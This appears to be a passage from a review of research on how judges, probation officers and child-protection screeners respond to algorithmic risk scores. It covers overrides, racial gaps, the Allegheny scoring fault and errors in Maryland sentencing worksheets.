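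Virginia officers may formally override the recommendation if they believe there are aggravating or mitigating circumstances, but they must explain why to the court in writing. Riley found that officers also influence scores informally, in ways that leave no record. One factor in the score is whether the defendant has a job of at least 20 hours a week or is a primary caregiver. One officer told Riley that he didn't care whether a defendant paid taxes on the work, because he thought the point was whether the job occupied the person's time. A stricter officer could count a roofer paid off the books as unemployed and give him a higher score.

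Sometimes a defendant gets no score because of something that happened in the jail. The Virginia tool requires an interview, and jail staff have to bring the defendant to it. Officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff avoided this work by falsely reporting that defendants had refused. A public defender told Riley that prosecutors or judges could then use the missing interview against the client, though it had nothing to do with whether the client would come back to court.

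Tools that need no interview leave less room for this, but they still require interpretation. The PSA counts prior violent convictions, and someone has to decide which local offenses are violent. A pretrial manager in a rural county complained to Riley that counties in her state filled in the same software fields differently because a state agency had told them to do whatever made the most sense.

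These practices complicate any comparison between a judge's decision and a recommendation, because a judge who follows the recommendation may be following an officer's opinion about the defendant. If the officer has corrected a mistake in the score, the judge's agreement will look like deference to the algorithm even though a human made the correction. The officer may also have added a mistake. Riley's interviews show that officers do these things, but not how often or whether their changes make the scores more accurate.

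### Race and the difference between one judge and many

After Kentucky introduced its recommendation, a racial gap in bail widened. Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, so the recommendation would have produced a small gap even if judges had applied it automatically. In slides from an earlier version of the study, Albright compares that hypothetical gap with the real one:

| Share released without money bail | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
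|---|---|---|---|
| If judges had always followed the recommendation | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 points |
| What judges did | 46.0% | 36.7% | 9.3 points |

Before the law took effect, judges treated lower-risk Black and white defendants about equally. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants.

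A statewide racial gap can appear even if no individual judge overrides the recommendation more often for Black defendants. Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 lower-risk defendants, and each has been releasing 30 percent of them without money bail. In the first judge's county, 5 percent of defendants are Black, and in the second's, 30 percent are. After the law takes effect, the first judge releases 50 percent of defendants of each race without money bail, and the second releases 35 percent of each. Across both counties, 44 percent of white defendants now avoid money bail but only 37 percent of Black defendants do, because a larger share of Black defendants come before the second judge, whose release rate rose less.

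Albright separated the two possibilities by comparing Black and white defendants who came before the same judge. About three quarters of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect disappeared, so most of the widening came from differences between judges. The remaining quarter, about 2 percentage points, could have been due to chance. In this analysis, it is the most that can be attributed to individual judges overriding the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

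Judges with a higher share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. The average response was 15 percentage points, and it was 3.8 points smaller for each 10-point increase in that share. Albright considered whether this reflected the judge's race, gender or experience, how competitive local elections were, earlier rates of misconduct, or the county's population and crime rate. In the slides, Albright tentatively suggests that a recommendation protects judges less from blame in counties with more Black defendants. If that is right, race affected these decisions through judges' expectations about the local public, even where a judge treated every defendant alike.

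Training judges to treat their own Black and white defendants equally would do little to close a gap that comes mostly from judges in some counties ignoring the recommendation. The analysis of race is not in the main text of the 2025 paper, so it deserves less weight than the finding that recommendations affect decisions.

Other courts may have a larger problem within each judge's decisions, as the selective adherence in Virginia's sentencing suggests.

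### New York City: low scores for risk, but not release

New York City's tool predicts whether a defendant will attend every court date. It scores people from 0 to 25, and here a higher score means lower risk. The tool recommends release on recognizance (without bail or supervision), recommends against it, or advises the judge to consider all options. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, compared these recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. Arnold Ventures, which also funded the PSA, paid for the study.

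The tool recommended release on recognizance for 88 percent of defendants. How often judges granted it depended heavily on the charge:

| Charge | Released when the tool recommended it | Released when the tool recommended against it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 4% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 11% |
| Misdemeanor | 83% | 25% |

In violent felony cases, judges almost always followed recommendations against release and usually overrode recommendations for it. They released only 39 percent of violent felony defendants with a perfect score of 25. In a separate validation study, 96 percent of released defendants with that score attended every court date.

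These overrides are hard to explain as predictions about court attendance. Among people whom the tool recommended for release and judges released, 92 percent of those charged with a violent felony attended every court date, compared with 90 percent overall. Judges followed the recommendation for 48 percent of people charged with violent assault but only 11 percent of those charged with violent firearm or weapons offenses. Yet earlier research by the same organization found that people facing felony weapons charges were more likely than others to return to court.

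New York law tells judges to impose only what is needed to secure the defendant's return to court, so they aren't supposed to set bail because they think someone is dangerous. But the law also lists factors they must consider, and since 2022 these have included a history of using or possessing a gun and whether the alleged offense caused serious harm. A judge who overrides the tool's recommendation in a gun case could be following that part of the law, worrying about public safety, or fearing bad publicity if the defendant shoots someone.

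Goh and colleagues also found a racial gap in how often judges followed the tool's recommendations to release. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges granted it to 43 percent of white defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 26 percent of Black defendants. The tool had recommended release for nearly the same share of each group. When the researchers accounted for borough, charge, criminal history, housing and other recorded facts, the gap between Black and white defendants fell from 17 to 9 percentage points.

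The researchers attribute the shrinkage to double counting. Judges were less likely to follow the recommendation for people with earlier warrants, recent convictions or no current address, although the tool had already taken points off for these. Green and Chen's online participants made a similar mistake with long criminal records. If the researchers are right, the 8 points that disappeared are still a problem, because judges put too much weight on facts that are more common among Black defendants.

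The remaining 9 points are not a direct measure of bias. The data lacked each defendant's exact charge, and one category grouped robbery with homicide, sex offenses and kidnapping. The data also lacked prosecutors' bail requests, which older research in the city suggests strongly influence judges. Unlike Albright's, the analysis cannot separate differences between judges from differences within one judge's decisions, because it accounted for the borough but not the individual judge.

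The study also does not show that judges considered the recommendations. The city gives the result to the judge, the prosecutor and the defense before the hearing, but the figures could be the same even if judges never read it. The 30 percent therefore measures how often judges' decisions matched the recommendations, and some of the departures may not be deliberate overrides.

### Do judges override because they know more?

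Judges might defend all these overrides by saying they have information the algorithm lacks. The New York researchers accept that judges need discretion to use such information, but that doesn't establish how many of the overrides it can explain.

Judges' knowledge of defendants can't explain Kentucky's response to the new law. Judges began releasing many more defendants without money bail when the law took effect on June 8, 2011, but nothing suggests that they suddenly learned more about them. In those additional cases, whatever the judge knew about the defendant was not a compelling reason for bail. Judges still overrode more than half of the recommendations after the law, and some of those overrides may have rested on good information, although judges had only a few minutes on the phone to learn it.

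Differences between New York's boroughs are also evidence against private information as the main explanation. Judges followed release recommendations for 72 percent of people charged with nonviolent felonies in the Bronx, but for only 39 to 43 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Private information could explain this gap only if judges in those three boroughs learned damaging facts about defendants far more often than Bronx judges did. Some of the difference reflects the mix of cases, since people charged in Manhattan had longer records. But after the researchers accounted for such differences, Bronx judges were still 11 percentage points more likely than Staten Island judges to follow a release recommendation across all types of charge.

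The double counting of warrants and convictions is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A fact the tool has already used is not private information, but the details behind it may be. The tool counts an old warrant the same way whether the defendant fled to another state or went to the wrong courtroom. A judge who asks what happened could have good reason to give the warrant more or less weight than the tool did.

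The New York researchers go too far when they treat the tool's success rate as proof that judges were wrong. The 90 percent attendance figure covers only people whom judges chose to release (the selective labels problem), so it would be just as high if judges had correctly detained the people who would not have returned to court.

Each explanation for the overrides predicts something different, and researchers could look for these patterns:

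| Reason for overriding | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Private information | Overrides predict misconduct better than the score, and improve when judges have more time or hear from a defense lawyer |
| Racial bias | The same judge sets a stricter standard for Black defendants, so those who only just qualify for release go on to commit less misconduct than white defendants who only just qualify |
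| Self-protection | Judges become harsher after a publicized crime or before an election, and more lenient when someone else shares responsibility for a release |

There is some evidence of self-protection beyond the Kentucky results. Angelova and colleagues found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime while on release. Such an arrest provides almost no information about the next defendant, but it is a vivid reminder that a bad release can damage a judge's reputation. It may also simply have frightened the judges.

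Racial bias is harder to isolate because judges can also treat groups differently for other reasons. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated that discrimination in bail decisions came partly from racial bias and partly from statistical discrimination, in which a judge relies on a group's average risk when judging an individual. They attributed the statistical discrimination to higher average risk among Black defendants and less precise information about each one's risk. A judge who discriminates in this way overrides a low score because they know too little about the defendant, and they might follow it if they had better information.

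These explanations can all apply to the same judge. A judge who correctly spots a defendant planning to flee may also demand stronger evidence before releasing a Black defendant and become stricter with everyone in an election year. Evidence that a judge has useful information therefore doesn't rule out bias, or vice versa.

Courts could make these questions easier to answer by recording more when a judge overrides a recommendation. If judges had to enter their own estimate of the risk and the specific fact that led them to override, researchers could check whether the score already accounted for that fact and whether people with similar facts later missed court. A reason like "flight risk" would not be enough, because it restates the judge's conclusion without giving the fact behind it. Requiring a fuller explanation would also make overrides take more work, and some judges would probably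 follow more recommendations as a result, including wrong ones.

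## What happens when the displayed score is wrong

For more than two years, a software fault in Allegheny County gave child-protection hotline screeners wrong AFST scores on thousands of calls. Researchers could not ethically introduce such errors on purpose, and the fault provides the most direct evidence on whether working staff copy an algorithm's mistakes. Screeners kept investigating most of the highest-risk families even when the score was too low. They may have done worse when the tool wrongly marked an investigation as mandatory, but only 41 of the calls studied had that error.

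### How the tool changed screening decisions

In a longer analysis published in 2022, De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked whether the AFST had changed screeners' decisions, because a wrong score can mislead only people who pay attention to scores. They compared 12,680 calls from the 19 months before the county introduced the tool with 10,946 calls from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice about those.

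The researchers then ran the model with the right inputs on both sets of calls. This showed which calls should trigger the mandatory screen-in alert, set at a placement score of 18.

| Share of calls investigated | Before the AFST | With the AFST |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that met the alert threshold | 65% | 77% |
| All other calls | 61% | 49% |

Before the county had the tool, screeners investigated the two groups at nearly the same rate, but afterwards the gap was 28 percentage points. In the team's first paper on the tool, from 2020, the rates for calls above the threshold are lower but rise by about the same amount, from 58 to 71 percent.

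The drop from 61 to 49 percent could have happened even if screeners didn't trust low scores, because the county has the staff to investigate only so many families. Opening more investigations in the top group leaves fewer for everyone else.

The researchers looked for other explanations and found none. Screening patterns were similar in 2015 and the first seven months of 2016, so decisions were not already drifting in this direction. The change also appeared among screeners who had handled at least 500 calls in each period, so staff turnover can't explain it.

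The extra investigations do not seem to have been wasted. Among calls that screeners sent for investigation, the share in which the county offered services to the family rose from 14 to 17 percent, and the share in which it reopened an earlier case rose from 11 to 16 percent. However, other county staff made both decisions, so neither is independent evidence that a child was in danger.

To find out which part of the tool had changed decisions, the researchers used a regression that accounted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. It works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For calls below the alert threshold, the tool's arrival multiplied the odds of an investigation by 0.54. For calls above it, there was a further multiplier of 3.2. A call above the threshold that once had a 65 percent chance of investigation, or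 odds of 1.86, therefore ended up with:

1.86 × 0.54 × 3.2 = 3.2, or a 76 percent chance

That is very close to the 77 percent in the table. Apart from the threshold, a one-point increase in the score affected screeners' decisions about as much before the tool arrived as after. The regression therefore attributes the change to the alert rather than the score itself. This looks like compliance, since screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a call that had an alert.

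That reading has two problems. The regression assumes that each point of score matters equally, but the researchers' more flexible models suggest otherwise. Before the tool, screeners distinguished between low-risk and moderate-risk families but hardly at all among high-risk ones. With the tool, the score mattered more at the top of the scale, even apart from the threshold's effect. The researchers decided against the obvious check of comparing calls that scored 17 with calls that scored 18, because the model's inputs change in steps and families on either side of the line may therefore differ in important ways.

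The second problem is that most of the calls above the threshold never displayed an alert, because of the software fault.

### How the fault produced wrong scores

When a screener ran the tool, the software looked up facts about the family in the county's databases, such as counts of past events. Some lookups returned zero when the true value was higher, so a family with three earlier investigations might be entered into the model as having none. The screener saw only the final score and could not tell from the screen that part of the history was missing.

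*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that screeners did not know about it. Some other scores differed from later recalculations only because people's roles in the case had changed after the call, for instance when the county identified a different adult as the perpetrator.

The correct score, in what follows, is the score the model produced when researchers reran it with the right inputs. It is still only a prediction, and it can be wrong about a family. The 2022 analysis compares it with the score that screeners saw:

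| Displayed score | No alert due, none shown | No alert due, alert shown | Alert due, none shown | Alert due and shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 2,506 | 33 | 53 | 60 | 2,652 |
| Correct | 1,730 | 7 | 223 | 498 | 2,458 |
| Too low | 3,820 | 1 | 1,682 | 333 | 5,836 |
| Total | 8,056 | 41 | 1,958 | 891 | 10,946 |

Only 22 percent of the displayed scores were exactly right, and more than half were too low. But De-Arteaga and colleagues report that only 10 percent of cases were off by more than five points, and they consider the displayed scores a generally reasonable guide to risk.

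Small errors mattered more near the alert threshold. Of the 2,849 calls that should have triggered an alert, 1,958 (69 percent) did not. An alert could be missed even when the displayed number was right, because only the placement score could trigger one. If a family scored 20 for a further call and the fault cut its placement score from 18 to 16, the screener still saw a 20 but no alert.

### Scores that were too low

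Suppose two families appear on the screen with a score of 12. The first family's score is correct. The second should have scored 16, but the fault erased some of its history. A screener who only follows the score will treat the two calls alike, while one who uses other information should investigate the second family more often.

In their 2020 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those where the score was too low and around 30 percent of the rest. Screeners also investigated about 30 percent of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose correct scores were that low. For families who should have triggered an alert, the investigation rate hardly varied with the displayed score, and it was just as high when the fault had lowered the placement score by more than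 12 points.

Investigators' findings from their visits support the same conclusion. Among families in the same 11-to-15 range whom screeners sent for investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Cheng and Chouldechova repeated the comparison with 14,475 calls from December 2016 to July 2018. At the same displayed score, calls with understated scores were 27 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. Accounting for factors such as the type of allegation and the children's ages, as well as the month and the supervisor, reduced the gap to 12 points. The method was stricter than that of the 2020 paper, but this is not an independent replication, since Alexandra Chouldechova worked on both studies and their data overlap.

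De-Arteaga and colleagues describe these decisions as corrective overrides. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that screeners copied whatever score they saw, but it is much weaker evidence that they corrected for the fault.

One reason to doubt that screeners were only restoring the missing points is that the gap of 12 percentage points is too big. In Cheng and Chouldechova's analysis, one extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points, so a gap of that size corresponds to a score error of about 11 points. Few scores were anywhere near that far off. Even if the true effect of each point were twice as large, correcting typical errors would not have produced a gap this big.

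The 2022 analysis also shows this difficulty by comparing calls with the same correct score. If screeners had only filled in the missing history in their heads, a family with a correct score of 16 would have had the same chance of investigation whether the screen showed 16 or 12. Instead, the odds of investigation were 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. A family with a 50 percent chance of investigation when the score was correct would have had a 63 percent chance when it was too low. A score that is too low can hardly have caused more investigations, so these families must have differed in some other way.

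Calls with wrong scores almost certainly differed from calls with correct ones, because the errors were not random. The fault could erase history only for families who had some. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained models that predicted the size of the error from other facts about the call much better than guessing would. Cheng and Chouldechova found that overstated scores were more common in calls about white children than in calls about Black children. Among investigated families whose correct scores were the same, the odds that the county offered services or reopened a case were 2.8 times higher if the displayed score had been too low.

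The families with understated scores were therefore riskier than even their correct scores indicated. A screener who hears that a parent has passed out with a baby in the bath will order an investigation at a displayed score of either 12 or 16. That is a good decision, but the screener would have made it with a working tool too, so it is weak evidence of what they would do in a less obvious case.

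In the later paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that their data can show that automation bias was absent, because screeners who treat right and wrong scores differently must be using other information. The same data cannot prove that the bias was present, because a difference in the other direction might just mean that the fault affected different families. This reasoning holds for the extreme form of bias, in which people follow the score whatever else they know, but it doesn't rule out a milder form. Understated scores could have discouraged screeners from investigating some families, while the seriousness of the calls more than offset that effect on average.

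### Missing alerts

The 1,958 calls with missing alerts are a useful test of compliance because no rule pushed screeners to investigate them. Screeners still investigated these calls at about the same rate as calls where the alert appeared.

That average again combines the effect of the missing alert with a difference in risk, because most of these families also had understated scores, and families with understated scores were riskier. The regression separates the two. On its own, a missing alert lowered the odds of an investigation by about a fifth, which would bring a 77 percent chance down to about 73 percent. The difference associated with understated scores outweighed this, so families with both a missing alert and an understated score were more likely to be investigated than comparable families whose scores were right.

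A drop of four percentage points is small compared with the change that followed the tool's introduction. If the words "mandatory screen-in" and the need for a supervisor's approval had caused most of the extra investigations above the threshold, most of those investigations should have disappeared when the alert was removed.

The researchers call this result surprising and suggest two explanations. First, most of the affected families still had fairly high displayed scores, which may have been enough to worry a screener. Second, the tool may have changed what screeners looked for. Green and Chen's lay participants gave risk more weight in their decisions when they saw a risk score, and using the AFST may similarly have led screeners to take a family's past more seriously. Those screeners would then look for old cases in the records even when the displayed score was wrong. If so, the tool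 influenced decisions through screeners' habits as well as through individual scores, and a study of wrong scores would miss much of its influence.

### Mistaken alerts and scores that were too high

The evidence is less favorable to screeners for the opposite mistake, an alert displayed in error. In the 2020 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that screeners investigated 66 percent of all calls with an alert but only 57 percent of those with a mistaken one. They took this as a sign that screeners could tell mistaken alerts from correct ones.

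The later data contain only 41 mistaken alerts, so the 57 percent figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points and is not clearly different from 66 percent. Even a clear difference would be weak evidence that screeners resisted the mistaken alerts. Families with a mistaken alert were by definition lower-risk than families with a deserved one, so screeners would probably investigate them less often even if the alert swayed every decision a little.

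According to the 2022 analysis, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times higher for families with a mistaken alert than for similar families with a correct score and no alert. That would raise a 50 percent chance of investigation to 71 percent. The p-value was 0.02, so the researchers do not count the result as statistically significant under their threshold of 0.01, although it would pass the more common threshold of 0.05. The county was also less likely to offer services or reopen a case after investigating the families with mistaken alerts, which would make sense if some of those investigations were unnecessary.

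De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that screeners had a slight tendency toward automation bias when an alert appeared. "Slight" fairly describes the number of families affected, but the estimated effect on each of them is large, though very uncertain.

The county's rules may explain why screeners handled the two mistakes differently. Screeners who saw a 3 were free to investigate anyway, but those who wanted to close a call despite an alert had to persuade a supervisor. Understated scores therefore tested whether staff would go beyond a low number when nothing prevented it, while mistaken alerts tested whether they would challenge an alert. Closing a call about a child who is later hurt is also a far more visible mistake than sending an investigator to a safe home.

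Overstated scores without an alert had a smaller effect. The odds of an investigation were 1.2 times as high as for other families with the same correct score, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 54 percent. When screeners investigated, the county was no less likely to offer services, so the additional investigations may have been justified. But a more flexible version of the model gives some reason for concern, because an investigation became more likely the more the fault had inflated a score, while the chance that it led to services stayed about the same. This estimate is imprecise because large overstatements were rare. The effect was also strongest for families whose correct scores were low, where an unnecessary investigation is most likely.

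Cheng and Chouldechova compared calls with the same displayed score and found that screeners investigated those whose score was too high only 3.7 percentage points less often than those whose score was correct. They suggest that overstatements may be "sticky", because screeners have trouble recognizing them and people tend to shift their predictions toward an algorithm's advice. But a gap of 3.7 percentage points corresponds to about three points of score, and many overstatements were probably no bigger than that, so screeners may have corrected more of them than the small gap suggests.

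### Screeners could correct scores without noticing the fault

The screeners did not know about the fault, and none of the three papers on it reports that they discovered it. They could still reach sound decisions because they had the information the tool had lost. They could look up the family's history in the county's records, and they had just spoken to the caller. Answering a call and writing it up took 25 to 35 minutes on average, while a Kentucky judge spent a few minutes on a bail decision by phone. Under the county's procedure, the screeners had also rated the family's risk themselves before running the tool.

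The online participants who failed to cancel out the errors in altered COMPAS scores had only a short profile to work from and could not check any information.

The Allegheny result is also limited evidence about other mistakes, because the screeners had access to the records. If a clerk attaches one family's investigations to another family's file, both the model and the screener who checks the file will use the wrong history. The software fault left the original records intact, which gave screeners close to the best possible chance of correcting the error. The result also doesn't show how screeners respond to the more common kind of error, in which the model has all the right facts but still makes a poor prediction.

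Screeners who use child-protection tools commonly have different facts from those used to calculate the score. *Better Together?* (2025), a later field experiment with another child-protection score, describes a model that draws mainly on a family's past involvement with the agency and does not use the current allegation. A family with a long history can correctly receive a high score and still need no investigation, because the caller has described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. Allegheny screeners probably overrode some alerts of this kind, and in those cases they were not correcting an error in the score.

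Decisions followed the displayed score more closely after the county fixed the fault. In calls about Black or white children, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a 0.6 percentage point increase in the chance of an investigation during the fault, and a 1.9 percentage point increase afterwards. This is consistent with screeners responding to the real facts all along, since a score calculated with facts missing will match their decisions less well. But the second version of the tool, in use since December 2018, took the current allegation into account, which alone could have brought scores closer to what screeners would have decided anyway.

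De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether showing screeners the inputs behind each score would have helped. A screener who saw "earlier investigations: 0" next to a long case history might have reported the fault within days, but another might have trusted the summary and never opened the history. The second possibility is a real risk for tools like the PSA, whose printout lists the inputs for the judge.

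### Whether experience helped

Many of the screeners had learned the job before the county introduced the AFST. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether this explained the screeners' success, and whether new staff who had always worked with a score would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova investigated that question.

The study divided 76 screeners into three groups. Eleven senior screeners had handled at least 300 calls before the tool arrived and at least 300 afterwards. Sixteen junior screeners had started after the tool arrived and had also handled at least 300 calls. The other 49, mostly temporary staff, together took about a quarter of the calls. Average risk scores and exposure to the fault were nearly the same for all three groups.

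Junior screeners were as good as senior screeners and temporary staff at disregarding an understated score. In calls without an alert, an understated score was associated with an increase in the investigation rate of 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for temporary staff. These differences could easily be due to chance. No group clearly reacted to overstated scores.

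Experience may have mattered for calls with an alert, where a supervisor had to approve any decision to close. When a senior screener handled one of these calls and the score was too high, an investigation was about 5 percentage points less likely than when the score was correct. Senior screeners may be better at persuading a supervisor that an alert is misplaced. But the three groups did not differ significantly from one another, and this part of the analysis covered only 1,494 calls.

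In general, senior screeners did follow the score less closely than junior ones. Each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones, a difference of about 15 percentage points between the bottom and the top of the scale for a senior screener and 21 for a junior one. Senior screeners also investigated more families overall. At a score of 13, about the average, a junior screener was roughly 6 percentage points less likely than a senior colleague to investigate a similar call.

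Junior screeners may rely more on the tool because they never learned to work without it. If so, agencies will become more dependent on their scores as older staff leave, which happens often in child protection. But temporary staff followed the score no more closely than senior screeners did, which doesn't fit the idea that less experience simply means more reliance. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes give complex calls to experienced screeners. If those calls depend more on details that no database contains, senior screeners would seem to rely less on the score even if they trusted it just as much.

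The study does not show which group made better decisions. A senior screener who departs from the score more often may be drawing on experience or may just be in the habit of investigating more families. The researchers had no good measure of which children were being mistreated, and they limit their conclusions to patterns in the decisions.

The most reassuring result, that new staff disregarded understated scores as often as veterans did, is therefore narrow. It comes from an office where experienced colleagues still handled about 40 percent of the calls. The data can't show whether new staff would do the same in an office where nobody remembered working without the tool.

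### Calculation errors in Maryland sentencing

Long before the AFST, mistakes in Maryland's sentencing worksheets created a similar natural experiment. Maryland has advisory guidelines that turn the facts of a case into a recommended sentence, and the people who completed the worksheets sometimes got the answer wrong. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied what judges did when the recommendation did not match the facts. People applied the fixed rules rather than software, but judges were in much the same position because they had an official number and, in the file, the facts needed to check it.

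The mistakes affected sentences for violent crimes and drug offenses, even though judges were free to ignore the recommendations. For violent crimes, judges tended to follow mistakenly low recommendations and discount mistakenly high ones. The researchers found no such asymmetry for drug and property offenses, which are simpler and more common.

This is almost the reverse of what happened in Allegheny County, where staff mostly disregarded scores that were too low and may have deferred to mistaken alerts. The two results are easier to reconcile if people more readily accept errors that favor what they already prefer. A hotline screener who fears missing an abused child can easily ignore a low score, but a judge who thinks the guidelines for violent crimes are too harsh has little reason to question a low recommendation and can cite it if anyone complains about the sentence. Stevenson and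 Doleac suspected that Virginia judges used low risk scores this way.

If that is what happened, the judges who went below mistakenly high recommendations may not have noticed any errors, and may have done so for the same reason they would have gone below correct ones. These judges would seem good at detecting errors if we counted only the mistakenly high recommendations, but prone to automation bias if we counted only the mistakenly low ones.

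The Maryland comparison depends on the errors being honest mistakes, unrelated to what the judge and the lawyers wanted. Bushway and colleagues believe they were. Errors were less common for frequent types of offense and among court staff who had completed more worksheets, as one would expect of honest mistakes. The assumption would fail if someone who already knew the parties had agreed on a short sentence filled in the worksheet to match. The agreed sentence would then have caused the low recommendation, rather than the reverse, and judges would seem to be following errors that they or the lawyers had wanted.

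Few defendants seem to have served much more or less time because of the guidelines or the mistakes in them. Parole boards later decided when to release people, and they offset most of the recommendations' influence on judges.

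## How child-protection workers use scores, and what follows for families

Child-protection workers seldom change a decision because of a risk score. Even so, when researchers in Colorado showed teams the scores of randomly chosen families, children in those families later had fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Seeing the scores did not lead teams to investigate more high-scoring families, so the benefit, if real, did not come from following the scores. In Allegheny County, the gap in how often screeners investigated Black and white families narrowed after the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), although automatic decisions based on the scores would have widened it.

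### What caseworkers say when they see a score

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of meetings in which small teams in Douglas County, Colorado, decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The county had recently introduced a tool from the designers of the AFST, and some of the teams, chosen at random, had access to its score. The county filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports.

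A team first looked up the family's history with the agency and the parents' court records. It then read the new report, discussed it and reached a view, which took about 12 minutes on average. A team with access to the tool opened it only after reaching a view. The tool used 460 facts to estimate how likely the child was to be living outside the home within two years. The screen showed this likelihood as a percentage, along with a score from 1 to 20 based on it, but the workers discussed only the score.

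Child-protection workers often made a game of guessing the risk score. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8 and a colleague guessed 15. Someone asked whether the family had a history with the agency and was told it was "not too bad." The first worker stuck with 8.

When the score matched the team's view, the workers said it made sense and moved on to the next report. The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. So if the team and the tool made the same mistake, no one would recheck it.

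Workers found scores in the middle of the scale useless. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number." One team couldn't decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation, so it opened the tool and saw an 8, but the score didn't help. The team didn't realize that an 8 was a low score because it treated the scale as if risk rose evenly from 1 to 20. Fewer than 5 percent of children with scores below 9 went on to live outside the home, compared with 35 percent of those who scored 20.

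When a score contradicted the team's decision, the workers usually explained why the tool was wrong. They closed one report despite a score of 19 because the parents' substance use was in the past and the agency had already investigated it. In another case, a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother. The team wanted to investigate regardless of the score, and one worker guessed that the family would have scored 1 without its long record, because the tool did not account for the injury.

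That criticism was sound, since the tool did not use the current report. The workers' other explanations were guesses. For example, they expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records either. All the workers had taken a three-hour course, though some admitted they hadn't read the training materials. A worker who can always attribute a high score to old history may dismiss a correct score as easily as a mistaken one.

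The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, the workers reconsidered the child's cuts. Scratching could have caused them, but nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, a team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the workers asked the colleagues handling that case to look into the new allegation too.

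Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association across the reports between the score and the decision to investigate. But the sample was small, and from their figures, the odds of an investigation for a family scoring 15 could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds for a family scoring 5. The workers also knew researchers were filming them. In the larger randomized trial that included these meetings, teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk families.

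### What workers think the score measures

Allegheny County's screeners also seem to treat the score as one fact among many. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues visited the hotline office in July 2021. They watched nine screeners and four supervisors at work for about three hours each, asked them to think aloud, and then interviewed them. The workers considered everything they knew about a call and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations. The researchers concluded that the workers were aiming at fundamentally different outcomes from those the AFST predicts.

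Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, learned from conversations with the county's screeners and supervisors that these workers focus mainly on the child's age and the allegation to judge whether the child is likely to be safe. The score instead estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years.

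One caseworker in Douglas County took a high score to mean that "there's a lot of risk factors." Supervisors in the Colorado trial described below remembered the score as a summary of the family's history. Both descriptions are reasonable, but neither mentions removal. A worker who closes a call despite a high score may accept that the family has a troubled history but be judging something else.

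### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the AFST had made the decisions alone. For calls from August 2016 to May 2018, they used scores recalculated without the software fault and assumed that the county investigated every child who scored 15 or more. The county has never used this rule, which would have led it to investigate 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Screeners working with the tool investigated 62 percent of Black children and 53 percent of white children, a gap of 9 points.

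Most of the difference came from decisions about Black children. For 22 percent of them, screeners closed a call that the rule would have investigated, and for about 13 percent, they investigated a call that the rule would have closed. For white children, the two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common. The algorithm's gap at the cutoff of 15 is nearly its widest for any cutoff from 10 to 20, but the screeners' gap was narrower than the algorithm's at every cutoff in that range.

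A narrower gap does not prove that the screeners were correcting errors. If more of the Black children were in danger, perhaps because their families were poorer, some of the gap was justified, and the screeners left some children at risk by closing calls about them.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners' decisions before and after they began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), using 79,725 calls from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the AFST, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child than one about a white child. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller.

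The two papers seem to contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues credit screeners with narrowing the algorithm's racial gap, and Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the algorithm with narrowing the screeners' gap. They are using different baselines:

| Black–white gap in investigation rates | Cheng and colleagues | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the AFST | 11.3 points | 10.9 points |
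| Screeners with the AFST | 9.0 points | 7.6 points |
| AFST alone | 20 points | Not estimated |

Both papers find that a gap of about 11 points shrank by 2 or 3 points. The remaining differences between their results probably come from how they counted. Cheng and colleagues counted children and began in 2015, while Rittenhouse and colleagues counted calls and covered more years before and after the change. When Rittenhouse and colleagues compared calls with similar allegations and the same risk score, the gap before the change was 6.4 points, and about half of it disappeared afterward.

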